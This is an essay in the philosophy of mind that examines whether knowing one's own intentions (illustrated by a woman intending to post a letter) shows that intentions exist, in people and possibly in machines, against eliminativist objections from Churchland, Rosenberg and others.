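# The argument from knowing one's own intentions to the existence of intentions, in other people and in machines

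## The argument step by step and the terms it uses

The argument from self-knowledge to the existence of intentions, in the philosophy of mind, starts from the fact that people can usually say what they intend to do and do not seem to work it out from evidence. A woman who means to post a letter on her way home seems to know this without inferring it from the stamped envelope in her bag. The argument moves from this knowledge to the conclusion that intentions exist, then that other people have them, and in some versions that certain machines have them too. Its main target is eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that everyday talk of them is as mistaken as talk of demons.

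As the woman with the letter might put it at five o'clock, still at her desk:

1. I know that I intend to post this letter on the way home.
2. Whatever anyone knows is true.
3. So I intend to post this letter on the way home.
4. So at least one intention exists. And since it is about something (posting the letter), intentionality exists as well.
5. Other people are like me in the relevant respects, so they have intentions too.
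6. Some machines are like us in those respects, in which case they probably have intentions, or none are, in which case likeness gives no reason to think that they do.

Steps 1 to 3 form a deduction. If *p* stands for "I intend to post this letter" and K*p* for "I know that *p*", then step 1 is K*p*, step 2 is the principle that K*q* implies *q* for any *q*, and *p* follows. Hardly anyone disputes step 2, which is part of what "know" means. For example, a man who was sure that the post office shut at six, when it shut at five, did not know when it shut. The deduction therefore depends almost entirely on step 1, but someone who doubts that the woman has any intentions will not grant that she knows she has one.

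The later steps are less certain. Step 4 moves from a verb to a noun, and this can be disputed. Some philosophers accept "she intends to post it" but deny that the sentence reports a mental state. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences from similarity, so their strength is a matter of degree, unlike the validity of a deduction. In step 6, finding that a machine is unlike people removes one reason for thinking it has intentions, but doesn't show that it has none.

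### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a state of being set on doing something, whereas intentionality is the property of being about something. Intentions have this property, and so do beliefs, hopes and fears. The woman's belief that the postman empties the box at six is about the box and the postman, but it is not an intention, and neither is her fear that she has the wrong address.

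The content of a mental state is what it is about. Philosophers follow Bertrand Russell in using "propositional attitude" for a mental state whose content can be stated with a that-clause or an infinitive, such as believing that it will rain or intending to post a letter. Intending fits the label a little awkwardly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that "I intend to go home" is hard to rephrase with a that-clause, because "I intend that I go home" sounds like a resolution about one's habits. Some philosophers conclude that the object of an intention is always an action, not a proposition. Others reply that the object is a proposition, in this case that one will get home by going home. Step 4 doesn't depend on which view is right, because on both views an intention is about something.

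The order within step 4 matters because intentions imply intentionality, but not the reverse. A proof that beliefs exist would establish intentionality without showing that anyone has ever intended anything. Similarly, a machine could have states that are about the world without intending to do anything in it.

### Intending, acting with an intention, acting intentionally

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the source of most later work on the subject, begins by dividing the topic into three parts, each of which can be illustrated with the letter. At five o'clock the woman intends to post it, though she has done nothing about it yet. At half past five she turns left out of the office with the intention of posting it. At twenty to six she intentionally drops it in the box. Anscombe did not think that the word "intention" changes its meaning from case to case. She defined intentional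 actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The agent can refuse that question by answering "I did not know I was doing that".

The argument needs the five o'clock case because the intention there is not an aspect of any action. In 1963 Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of action, held that "the intention with which" someone acts names no state or event. He thought the phrase only redescribes the action in terms of the agent's reason, meaning something she favours together with a belief that the action has that feature. If every mention of intention worked like this, step 4 would fail, because the noun "intention" would name nothing. By 1978 he had given up this view because he saw that people can intend to do things they have taken no step towards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of intending to review a book one has yet to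 open.

Michael Thompson, among others, did not follow him. Thompson argues that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however faintly, much as people say today that a friend "is visiting the zoo next Thursday". On Thompson's account, the woman's step 3 is true, but step 4 establishes the existence of an action in its earliest stage, not a mental state. The account has trouble with intentions such as not being hit by a car on the way home, because it is hard to say which action is under way.

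Michael Bratman, the American philosopher who did most to make planning central to the subject, argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. If he is right, we can't skip the five o'clock case and infer that the woman intended to post the letter from the fact that she posted it intentionally. That inference relies on what Bratman calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. He asks us to imagine an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, trying to guide a missile into a target in each. Both games are difficult, and she doubts that she will hit either target. She also knows that the machines are linked so that she can't hit both. Hitting either one earns a reward, so she tries for both, and by skill she hits target 1. She hit it intentionally, so on the Simple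 View she intended to hit it. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that as well. She would then have had two intentions that she knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational. But it wasn't irrational to try for both targets, so Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false.

Hugh McCann, a critic of Bratman, thinks that this multiplies intention-like states needlessly. A defender of the Simple View can also say that the requirement that intentions be consistent has exceptions, and that the player's case is one. The dispute does little to weaken the argument, because Bratman still holds that anyone who acts intentionally intends *something*. It does mean that an onlooker who sees a neighbour act intentionally can infer that the neighbour intended something, but not directly what it was.

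### What intentions do

The argument would not need to treat intentions separately if they were just strong desires. Bratman thinks they are more than that because of the role they play in planning. Bratman (1987) sets out this role at book length, and *Planning and the Stability of Intention* summarises it in a short example. Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. That settles whether to go, but he still has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would do, except that he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing any costs. He then considers a cab and a bus, weighing speed and convenience against price.

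The letter works the same way on a smaller scale. Once the woman has decided to post it, she stops asking whether to. She now has to find a stamp and choose a route that passes a postbox, and she turns down a lift that would take her straight home. A desire has no such effects. A person who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend both. Bratman adds that intentions normally control conduct when the time comes, and that they resist reconsideration, since a plan that was constantly reopened would be useless. He thinks people need states like this because they often lack time to deliberate and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) still describes plans in these terms.

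This account gives "the relevant respects" in steps 5 and 6 some definite meaning. One can look for a state in another person or a machine that closes a question, prompts a search for means and screens out conflicting options. Whether a state that does all this is thereby an intention is contested.

The woman may know that she intends to post the letter without knowing that she will post it. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* describes a case of Bratman's in which a man intends to stop at a store on the way home but does not believe he will, because he knows how absent-minded he is. Some philosophers reject such cases because they hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If such cases are possible, step 1 claims fairly little, and a letter still in the woman's bag at midnight would show that she forgot to post it, not that she lacked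 the intention at five o'clock.

### Churchland's case against everyday psychology

The argument is needed because some philosophers deny that people have intentions. Paul Churchland gives the best-known denial in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argues that our everyday understanding of the mind, which he calls folk psychology, is a theory, that it is radically false, and that a completed neuroscience will displace it. He lists intentions among the states that folk psychology uses to explain what people do.

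Churchland first argues that folk psychology is a theory, and so could be false. People explain and predict one another's behaviour with great success, and he argues that explanation requires laws, if only rough ones. One such law is that if someone desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring *p* about, and is able to bring *q* about, then barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies she brings *q* about. The woman wants her sister to have the news, believes that posting the letter will get it to her, and is able to post it, so she posts it. For Churchland this has the same form as the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*, except that folk psychology uses propositions to relate states of mind where physics uses numbers to relate things. Aboutness is then a feature of how the theory's concepts are built rather than a mystery of nature.

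Churchland gives three reasons for thinking folk psychology false. First, it fails to explain mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, memory, perceptual illusions, or how anyone catches a fly ball on the run. Learning is the worst case. According to folk psychology, learning is the storing and handling of propositional attitudes, but infants have to learn how to do that. Second, the theory has lost ground and barely improved. People once explained the wind and the sea by their anger and fury, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to apply such explanations literally only to humans and the higher animals. Churchland says we still explain human behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Third, folk psychology stands apart from the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account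 of human beings, and beliefs and intentions have no visible place in it. He compares their position to that of alchemy when chemistry was taking shape.

The list of failures is the weakest part of this case. A theory that doesn't explain sleep is incomplete, but Churchland himself grants that such failures do not yet show it to be false. The isolation from neuroscience is more serious, though its force depends on what neuroscience eventually finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts two ways in which a new theory can treat the objects of an old one. Physicists still accepted that light exists after they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, whereas doctors stopped believing in demons because they found nothing in mental disorder that they could sensibly identify with them. If intentions turned out to be brain states, they would still exist,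 as light does, and step 4 would survive.

Functionalists have another answer. They define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, so on their view a failure to match intentions neatly with brain tissue proves little. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended the spirit of mercury in the same way, by defining it as whatever makes a substance shine and melt. The parallel shows that a functional definition can protect a bad theory from refutation, but not that folk psychology is a bad theory. Churchland's conclusion is more cautious than his tone. At this stage he claims only that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination".

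Part of his case is directly against step 1. He says that an introspective judgment is a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with the concepts of a theory, so it can be no more reliable than the theory. People were once certain that they saw the heavens turn. On this view, something happens in the woman when she says that she intends to post the letter, but "intending" may be the wrong description of it.

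### Appeals to self-knowledge

A natural answer to this sort of doubt is that one knows one's own mind better than any theory. The classic source is Descartes, who supposes in the *Meditations* that a demon deceives him about the whole external world, and finds that he still cannot doubt that he seems to see and hear. He counts willing, which is at least closely related to intending, among the acts of a thinking thing that survive the doubt. Lynne Rudder Baker appealed to self-knowledge against eliminativism in 2013.

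Descartes's version is stronger than the argument requires. Readers commonly take him to hold that beliefs about one's own mind cannot be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* reports that philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject this thesis. Step 1 is only the claim that the woman knows this one thing on this one afternoon. She can know it and still sometimes be wrong about her jealousy or her motives, just as people know what they see although they are subject to illusions.

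The philosopher William Lycan lists the appeal to introspection as one of four common replies to eliminativism. The others are that folk psychology is not a theory at all, that people cannot do without it, and that eliminativism refutes itself, since whoever asserts it must believe it. He thinks the self-refutation charge is hopeless and the appeal to introspection could become a powerful defence, though he argues for his own view by comparing how plausible the rival premises are. He adds that no one accepts eliminativism without qualification, though the Churchlands and some others have treated it as a good bet. So the argument has to include a reason for step 1 that could persuade someone who thinks intentions may well not exist.

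### Where the argument can be attacked

- The awareness of intending may itself be an illusion, as the philosopher Alex Rosenberg holds, and then the woman does not know what she claims to know in step 1.
- She may have intentions but learn of them as other people do, by interpreting what she does and says, and so be open to the same mistakes.
- "I intend to post the letter" may be true without reporting any inner state, which would leave step 4 with a true sentence and no mental item behind it.
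- The state may exist and yet have no definite content, so that nothing makes it an intention to post this letter rather than something vaguer.
- One's own case is a single case, and a single case may be too little to support a conclusion about everyone else.
- The likeness between people and machines may hold in what they say and do and fail in whatever it is that makes a state an intention.

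## From knowing that I intend to the existence of intentions

The deduction from the woman's self-knowledge to the existence of intentions is valid if one premise is added. To get from "I intend to post this letter" in step 3 to the noun "intention" in step 4, she must assume that whoever intends to do something is in a state of intending to do it. Thompson and the early Davidson would deny this. With that premise, the conclusion follows. If this state of hers is an intention, then something is an intention, just as "this tree is an oak" entails that there are oaks.

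The conclusion is modest, since it contradicts only the view that there are no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder view, also called eliminativism, on which an everyday category can apply to real things and still be useless to science. For example, weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category "weed". Someone who held this milder view about intentions could accept step 4.

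Parent (2022), in *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, sets out the same argument using a judgment instead of an intention. If reflection alone can justify someone in believing that she is now judging that water is wet, it can also justify her in believing that at least one judgment exists, and so that eliminativism is false. Parent is agnostic about eliminativism, but an agnostic has to resist this argument just as much as an eliminativist does, because it would show that eliminativism is false. The argument's validity alone doesn't give either of them a reason to accept its conclusion, since "Intentions exist, so intentions exist" is also valid.

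### Why a valid argument can fail to support its conclusion

Epistemologists say that justification *transmits* from a premise to a conclusion when having a reason to believe the premise, and seeing that the conclusion follows, gives someone a reason to believe the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools, so he has absorbed a lethal dose and will therefore die shortly. Anyone who learns what he ate gains a reason to expect his death.

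Another of Wright's examples is just as valid but gives no new reason to believe its conclusion. The speaker knows that nobody can tell the twins Jessica and Jocelyn apart. She sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that the girl is Jessica, and infers that the girl is not Jocelyn. But the girl's looks are a reason to think that she is Jessica only if the speaker already has some other reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn, so the inference can't provide that reason. A passport in Jessica's name would support "this is Jessica" without any earlier reason to rule out Jocelyn, and the same inference would then give the speaker a reason to think that the girl isn't Jocelyn.

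Wright argues that evidence often supports a claim only given certain background information. A boiling kettle shows that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if the liquid is water and the kettle is near sea level. If the evidence for an argument's premise depends on background information that includes the conclusion, the argument cannot provide a first reason to believe that conclusion. This is compatible with *closure*, the principle that someone who has justification for a premise and knows what it entails also has justification for what it entails. If the speaker is justified in thinking that the girl is Jessica, she is also justified in thinking that the girl isn't Jocelyn, but she needed the second justification before she could have the first.

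The woman's evidence is that it seems to her that she intends to post the letter. The premise is that she does intend to, and the conclusion is that there are intentions. If Churchland is right that introspective judgments apply the concepts of a theory, her case looks like that of the twins. Her impression would then support the premise only if the theory were roughly correct, and the theory could hardly be roughly correct if there were no intentions.

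A well-known example about a zoo suggests that someone who has never heard of eliminativism is no better placed. A visitor sees what look like zebras, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not mules in disguise. Arguably the animals' look can't rule out disguised mules, since those would look the same. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard points out that an ordinary visitor has other grounds for ruling them out, because disguising mules would be costly and slow, would bring no comparable benefit, and would be easy to expose. The woman may likewise have other grounds for believing in intentions. One is that people who credit each other with beliefs and desires predict each other very well, though eliminativists reply that phlogiston theory also seemed successful until chemists had an alternative. But if her case rests on people's success at prediction, it no longer rests on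 self-knowledge, because anyone can observe that success.

A defender might object that the woman simply knows her intention, without inferring it from an impression, just as a visitor with good eyesight simply sees that the animal is a zebra. Wright proposed a further test for such cases. In its original form, justification fails to transmit if some rival possibility would hold were the conclusion false, and the person couldn't tell her state apart from one in which that rival held. Brian McLaughlin objected that this test rules out too much. Someone who sees a fox in the garbage can surely infer that it isn't a cat, even though he might have been mistaken without noticing. Wright then narrowed the test to rivals that would undermine the method used to reach the belief. A cat in the garbage would not cast doubt on eyesight in general. But if people had impressions of intending and no intentions,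 looking inward would be a bad way to find out what anyone intends, so the woman's argument still fails the narrower test.

This does not show that she is wrong. The girl in the example may well be Jessica. An argument that fails to convince a doubter may also still give some support to its conclusion. Wright and Martin Davies once treated failing to convince and failing to support as almost the same, but most epistemologists now separate them, because whether an argument resolves doubt depends on the audience. Wright also describes arguments that seem to strengthen a justification someone already has, although they could not have provided it in the first place. Moretti and Piazza discuss such arguments in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't* and use them to revise Wright's account. So the argument from knowing one's own intentions might make someone who already believes in intentions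 more confident, though an eliminativist would have no reason to accept its first step.

### Refuting an empirical theory from an armchair

Introspection can refute some empirical claims. A resident with a headache can refute "Nobody in this street has a headache" from her own experience. It is therefore a weak objection to say only that eliminativism appears to be an empirical claim about what goes on in brains, and that it would be odd if introspection could refute it. Parent cites Fred Dretske and Sven Bernecker as philosophers who accept introspection but try to avoid the result that it refutes eliminativism.

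Dretske has a more specific reason for resisting the result, which comes from his account of content. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, he argues that nothing is about anything just because of its internal makeup. The alcohol in a thermometer represents the temperature because people have given it that job. The same alcohol bottled as medicine would still expand in the heat but would no longer represent anything. Brain states get their jobs from their history instead of from a designer. Someone looking at a thermometer can tell what temperature it shows, but not that it is a thermometer rather than an ornament. Dretske holds that introspection likewise tells a person *what* she thinks but not *that* she thinks it.

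Dretske defends the distinction with a telephone call. Harold rings his friend Clyde on a clear line and says that he is going on vacation. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers sometimes ring him and imitate Harold perfectly. Clyde can hear what Harold said, but he can't hear that Harold said it. To know that, he has to trace the call. Dretske thinks that perception and memory are limited in the same way. A person can remember having granola for breakfast, but she can't remember that the past is real. He accepts that this means giving up closure, since having had breakfast entails that there was a past.

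If Dretske is right, the woman can know by introspection that it is *posting the letter* that she intends, but not that she intends anything. Eliminativists would then have no need to deny the part of step 1 that she knows by introspection. The two parts are hard to separate, because knowing what one intends ordinarily includes knowing that one intends it. *Dretske on Self-Knowledge and Contrastive Focus* (2017) treats this as a puzzle about whether the knowledge Dretske allows differs from the knowledge he denies.

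In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann accepts much of Dretske's theory but argues that the sceptical result doesn't follow. On one of Dretske's definitions, a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal would not have occurred otherwise. An inner state could have occurred without the history that gives it content, so the state does not carry the information that it has content, but Grundmann points out that its effects do. A certain state in a frog's brain makes the tongue snap because states of that type went with passing flies in the frog's ancestors. Without that history, the state would not have had that effect. Lightning might in principle assemble a duplicate frog in a swamp, with the same wiring and no history, but Grundmann says this possibility is too remote to matter. Dretske himself thinks the possibility of a deceiving demon is too remote to stop eyesight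 from carrying information.

This seems a good reply on Dretske's own terms, but it does little to help the woman convince anyone. On Grundmann's view, the functional role of her state has to be present, but she needn't have conscious access to it. She could therefore know that she has thoughts without having anything to offer a doubter.

According to Grundmann, Bernecker doubts that people can know by introspection which attitude they have to a content, for example whether they believe it, wish for it or are merely considering it. The woman's state would be about posting the letter whether she intended to post it or only wished to. If she couldn't tell these apart by introspection, she couldn't get step 1 from it, even if it showed beyond doubt that she had some state about the letter. Grundmann answers that beliefs and perceptions arise in different modules of the mind, so a state's origin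 indicates which attitude it is. That answer assumes that brain states fall into roughly the kinds that folk psychology describes, which eliminativists dispute.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

This sort of error seems impossible with a few thoughts. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, drew attention to such thoughts in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). Someone has to think that water is wet in order to think "I am now thinking that water is wet", so having the thought makes it true. Descartes's "I doubt" is similar, since doubting whether one doubts makes it true.

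"I intend to post the letter" is different. Judging that one intends something takes a moment, whereas intending it means having settled the matter, with the effects on later planning that Bratman describes. A man may sincerely tell himself every January that he intends to learn Portuguese without ever having settled on doing it. If a colleague asks the woman whether she is going to post the letter, she may make up her mind as she says "yes, I intend to". Even then, her decision creates the intention, and she could have made the same judgment without deciding anything.

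It is therefore easier to argue from the self-verifying thoughts to intentionality than to intentions. "I am now thinking that water is wet" is about water, so if anyone has ever thought it, something has content. To establish that intentions exist too, one would need to show that any creature with thoughts also intends things. Perhaps people sometimes intend to think, as when someone sits down to think about her tax return, but many thoughts just occur to people, and the thought about water could be one of them.

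Even the step to intentionality can be challenged. Parent replies on the eliminativist's behalf that Descartes's reasoning shows only that nobody can rationally doubt "I doubt". Eliminativists can accept that, because they hold that nobody doubts anything. Descartes then infers that "I doubt" is true because the thinker must be certain of it. But certainty is also a propositional attitude, so this assumes what eliminativists deny. The same reply works against Burge's example: the thought is true if anyone thinks it, but an eliminativist will say that no one does. In Parent's version, a person "affirms" a sentence by producing a string of words that is then available for further processing, without any content being involved, much as a computer handles a line of code.

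The reply is consistent, but it requires eliminativists to say something hard to accept, that nobody who ever wondered about anything had a thought about it. Eliminativists answer the charge of self-refutation similarly, by denying that asserting a view requires believing it. Self-verifying thoughts show that some errors about one's own mind are impossible for anyone who has thoughts, but they don't show an eliminativist that anyone has thoughts.

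### Lycan's appeal to wanting a beer

Lycan tries to avoid this stalemate by comparing how plausible the rival claims are. His argument appeared as "A Particularly Compelling Refutation of Eliminative Materialism" in *The mind as a scientific object* (2005), edited by Erneling and Johnson. He returned to the topic in *On Evidence in Philosophy* (2019).

The argument is modelled on the English philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to idealists, philosophers who said that there are no material objects. A valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion can't all be true, so it is reasonable to give up whichever of these is least plausible. J. M. E. McTaggart, one of the idealists, assumed that every existing thing has proper parts that are themselves substances. Moore was far surer that he had hands than that this assumption was true, so he could reject the idealist's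 argument without working out which premise was false.

Applied to the letter, an eliminativist's argument might run as follows:

1. Neuroscience finds nothing in the brain that works as folk psychology says intentions work.
2. If neuroscience finds nothing of that sort, there are no intentions.
3. So there are no intentions, and the woman does not intend to post the letter.

Scientists might one day establish premise 1, but premise 2 is philosophical. Lycan claims that any argument for eliminativism needs at least one philosophical premise to get from scientific findings to the claim that something doesn't exist. He thinks no such premise could be as credible as the claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. He then adds a first-person example, that he himself wants beer.

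Lycan answers the worry that this is dogmatic by saying that Moore allowed science to overturn common sense. Astronomers showed that the earth moves, and physicists showed that a granite boulder is mostly empty space. But Moore denied that a bare philosophical intuition could do the same, and Lycan says that such intuitions "can only throw spitballs". David Lewis was similarly modest about philosophy. Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* quotes him as saying that people come to philosophy with opinions they already hold, and that it is not philosophy's business to undermine or justify them to any great extent.

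Churchland's comparison with alchemy and witchcraft suggests another objection, since people were once confident of those too. Lycan answers that they were never common sense in Moore's sense, which covers only beliefs that every normal human being holds every day. This distinction is fair, because a seventeenth-century villager could go for weeks without thinking about witches but would want food every day.

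However, a claim can be refuted even if everyone believes it. Almost everyone used to believe that the sun travelled across the sky every day, and Lycan accepts that astronomers refuted them. His argument therefore depends on a contrast between astronomers, who refuted common sense by science, and eliminativists, who need philosophy as well. This contrast is hard to maintain, because astronomers also needed a principle to get from their theory to a conclusion about what exists. The principle was roughly that if the best account of the heavens does not include a daily motion of the sun, then there is no such motion. Hardly anyone would call this metaphysics, but it resembles premise 2 above. Lycan could reply that premise 2 is much less secure, because "the sun moves" is a claim about the things astronomers study, while "she intends to post the letter" is not a claim about neurons. That is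 a good reason to doubt premise 2, but Lycan would have to examine the premise to give it, and he says that he can reject the argument without knowing what its premises are.

Ann Wilbur MacKenzie put a related objection to Lycan. Suppose linguists found empirically that "she believes that *p*" entails some further claim, and scientists then found that claim to be false. Eliminativism would follow with no philosophical premise. Lycan discusses a deliberately absurd example in which the further claim is that the believer has a live turtle in her brain. He replies that the claim must be both part of what "believes" means and refutable by science, and that these requirements are hard to meet together. If the claim really is part of the meaning, such as that the believer tends to assert what she believes, other things being equal, it is hard to see how science alone could refute it. If science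 could refute the claim, such as that a state of her brain has a certain content, then it is not plausibly part of the meaning, since philosophers who deny that beliefs are inner states may be mistaken but aren't contradicting themselves.

This reply defends "she intends to post the letter" by weakening what it implies about her inner state, which causes trouble for step 4. Lycan worries that he may have proved too much, since eliminativism seems to be an empirical claim and he leaves no way to defend it. He suggests a compromise in which the boulder is solid in the sense that it is hard and resists pressure, but not in the sense that it is filled with matter all the way through. Science might similarly force people to separate a superficial sense of "believe" from one that commits them to more, though he thinks no eliminativist has yet shown this. If the same happened to "intend", step 3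 would be true in the superficial sense, but the inner state that step 4 requires might not exist.

Ballantyne, in a review of *On Evidence in Philosophy*, finds a further problem. Lycan endorses a Principle of Humility in the book, according to which a person doesn't know something if people who are just as intelligent, well informed about the matter and unbiased deny it for reasons. Many able philosophers reject Moore's way of arguing, so by his own principle Lycan doesn't know that it works. Ballantyne suspects that the common-sense beliefs Lycan defends in this way are then uncertain too. That inference seems hasty, since someone can know that she has hands without knowing the right answer to a sceptic. But the principle could also apply directly to step 1. If Churchland is as able as anyone and denies on reflection that the woman intends anything, the woman would not know that she does.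 Lycan's best answer may be that even the Churchlands have not asserted eliminativism outright.

### How strongly the impression supports intentions

Bayes's theorem makes the comparison of plausibility more exact. Let I be the claim that people have intentions, and E the fact that people have the impression of intending things. Then the probability of I, given E, is

P(I | E) = P(E | I) P(I) / [P(E | I) P(I) + P(E | not-I) P(not-I)].

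Suppose, for illustration, that someone begins undecided, with P(I) = 0.5, and thinks the impression 99% likely if there are intentions. If she thinks it only 10% likely without them, the impression should raise her probability to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.05), or about 91%. If she thinks it 90% likely without them, it should raise her probability only to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45), or about 52%, because eliminativism makes the impression almost as likely.

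The starting probability matters too:

| Probability of intentions beforehand | Afterwards, if the impression is 10% likely without intentions | Afterwards, if it is 90% likely without intentions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 11% |
| 50% | 91% | 52% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Lycan is in effect in the bottom row. He thinks ordinary claims about what people want are so plausible to begin with that explaining the impression away would barely make them less plausible. An eliminativist will reply that this confidence already reflects a lifetime of having the impression, so treating the impression as new evidence would count it twice.

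The description of E must also be neutral. If E were "the woman is aware of her intention", its probability under eliminativism would be zero, so using it as evidence would assume that eliminativism is false. Both sides can accept that people readily say they intend things, and that something happening in them prompts them to say so.

The calculation goes straight from the impression to intentions in general, without first establishing that the woman intends to post this letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of Wright's examples, in which evidence works the same way. A spectator sees Jones kick a ball between the posts, concludes that he has scored, and infers that a soccer game is taking place. But what the spectator saw supports the existence of the game directly, and would do so even if an official had signalled offside and the goal did not count. Likewise, if the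 woman were only toying with the idea of posting the letter, her impression could still be evidence that people have intentions. On this approach she doesn't need the knowledge claimed in step 1, but she establishes only a probability that intentions exist.

Most of the disagreement then concerns how likely the impression would be if there were no intentions. Rosenberg calls the impression an illusion, and Parent traces it to the way people learn to talk about themselves. Even if such an explanation would make the impression 90% likely if true, the impression may be less likely than that, because the explanation may itself be improbable. Suppose that, if there are no intentions, there is a 20% chance that brains work as the explanation says. Suppose also that the impression is 90% likely if they do and 5% likely if they don't. The probability of the impression without intentions is then 0.2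 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. Someone who started at even odds should end up about 82% confident that there are intentions.

The impression supports the version of eliminativism that includes that explanation. In this example, it raises that version's probability from 10% (half of the 20%) to about 15%, even though the probability of eliminativism as a whole falls from 50% to about 18%. The impression counts heavily against versions that have no account of it, but pointing to it again doesn't refute eliminativists who have a good one. Refuting them requires showing that their account is unlikely to be true of real brains or that it doesn't explain the impression.

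## The objection that awareness of intending is an illusion

Eliminativists who try to explain away the impression of intending often draw on a story from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars imagines an early people whose language covers only what anyone can observe. They can say that a man is limping, that he would shout if someone trod on his foot, and what his words mean, but they have no words for thoughts. In Garfield's (1989) retelling, in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, a genius named Jones notices that people often talk while they do something intelligent, and that the talk helps to explain what they do. He suggests that when people act intelligently in silence, something like speech goes on inside them and guides them in the same way. He calls these inner episodes thoughts. Nobody has ever reported having one, but the theory predicts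 behaviour so well that people adopt it. They learn to apply it to their neighbours and then to themselves, until they can say "I think that it will rain" without watching their own behaviour, and are right more often than an onlooker would be.

The story works for intentions too. Jones hears a neighbour mutter "I'll post this letter", and sees her hunt for a stamp and take the long way home. When another neighbour does the same without speaking, Jones supposes that she said the words silently to herself. Once the theory has spread, the second neighbour learns to say "I intend to post this letter" without first looking at the stamp in her hand. It seems to her that she is just reporting what she finds in herself, but the words she uses come from Jones's theory.

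Sellars told the story to attack what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that people know some of their own states, as the states they are, without relying on anything else they know. He did not conclude that there are no thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the everyday theory of mind was correct, though it could have been false.

Paul Churchland developed the objection further in a 1979 book, whose argument Garfield reconstructs. Churchland distinguishes having a sensation from judging that one has it. A baby can feel thirst but can't judge that it is thirsty, because it hasn't learned the concept. He thinks such concepts get their meaning from the laws of folk psychology, so a woman who says "I intend to post the letter" is applying part of that theory to herself. Her report is true only if there are intentions, and there are intentions only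 if the theory is at least roughly true. If it isn't even roughly true, every report of an intention is false, however sincere it is and however readily it comes to mind.

This does not show that folk psychology *is* false. A radiologist also needs a theory to see a fracture in an X-ray, and she is usually right. Churchland needs another reason to reject folk psychology.

Garfield accepts Sellars's story but thinks Churchland misuses it. He points out that a word can start out as part of a theory and later stop depending on it. "Nervous" was once a scientific term, but a man who says he is nervous before an interview no longer relies on any science of nerves. If "intend" has changed in the same way, folk psychology could fail as a science without making "I intend to post the letter" false. This is a fair reply to the claim that the word still gets its meaning from a set of laws. It doesn't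 settle whether intentions exist, though, because everyday words such as "ghost" can also fail to refer.

Garfield also argues that most sentences beginning "I believe" are not introspective reports. Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is normally just asserting that snow is white, which Garfield calls professing a belief. People only occasionally try to work out what they believe, for example in psychotherapy, and then they observe themselves much as they would observe someone else. In a footnote he extends the distinction to "intend", since a person can either report an intention or announce it in acting. If the woman is announcing her intention, she isn't applying a theory to an inner state, so Churchland's argument does not apply to her. But then it is less obvious that she is expressing something she knows, as step 1 requires.

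Garfield also charges that Churchland brings back the Given without noticing. If introspective reports are theoretical inferences, he argues, the woman must first be aware of the state she is theorising about, and that awareness can't depend on the theory. But Garfield allows that people can apply a concept without inferring anything, as when someone sees a tree and takes it for a tree. Churchland can say the same about introspection. On this view, a state of the woman's brain causes her to say "I intend to post the letter" without her first being aware of that state, and her words may still misdescribe it.

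### Rosenberg on conscious thoughts without content

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, thinks that neuroscience supplies the missing reason for rejecting the theory. His main evidence is research on how rats find their way, for which John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014. Some cells in and around a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the animal is and which way it is heading. An experimenter can tell where the rat is by recording which cells fire, in what order and how strongly. She can also use patterns that reach the hippocampus from the prefrontal cortex to predict which of two paths the rat will take. Rosenberg says that nothing in these circuits is about anything, because one set of cells just sets off another until the rat turns. Human brains have the same types of neurons in a similar arrangement, so he concludes that they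 contain no propositional attitudes either.

The pattern that predicts the rat's turn is the closest thing in this research to an intention. A defender of intentions could call it a very simple intention, since it determines which way the rat will go. Rosenberg says that such processes do what beliefs do "without being anything like beliefs". He seems to assume that if a state had content, a scientist would find it in the firing itself. Many defenders of content locate it outside the firing, as Dretske did when he located it in a state's history.

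Rosenberg's answer relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of what neuroscientists mean by "representation". Roughly, a brain state represents something outside it if the state varies with that thing or shares its structure, and if the animal uses this relation in a process that evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has stabilised. Rosenberg accepts that neuroscientists use the word this way, but denies that representation in this sense amounts to aboutness. He notes that Shea deliberately leaves out consciousness, justification, giving reasons to other people, and sentence-like structure, all of which seem to matter to everyday beliefs and intentions. So the research fits both Rosenberg's view and the view that content is more modest than people supposed.

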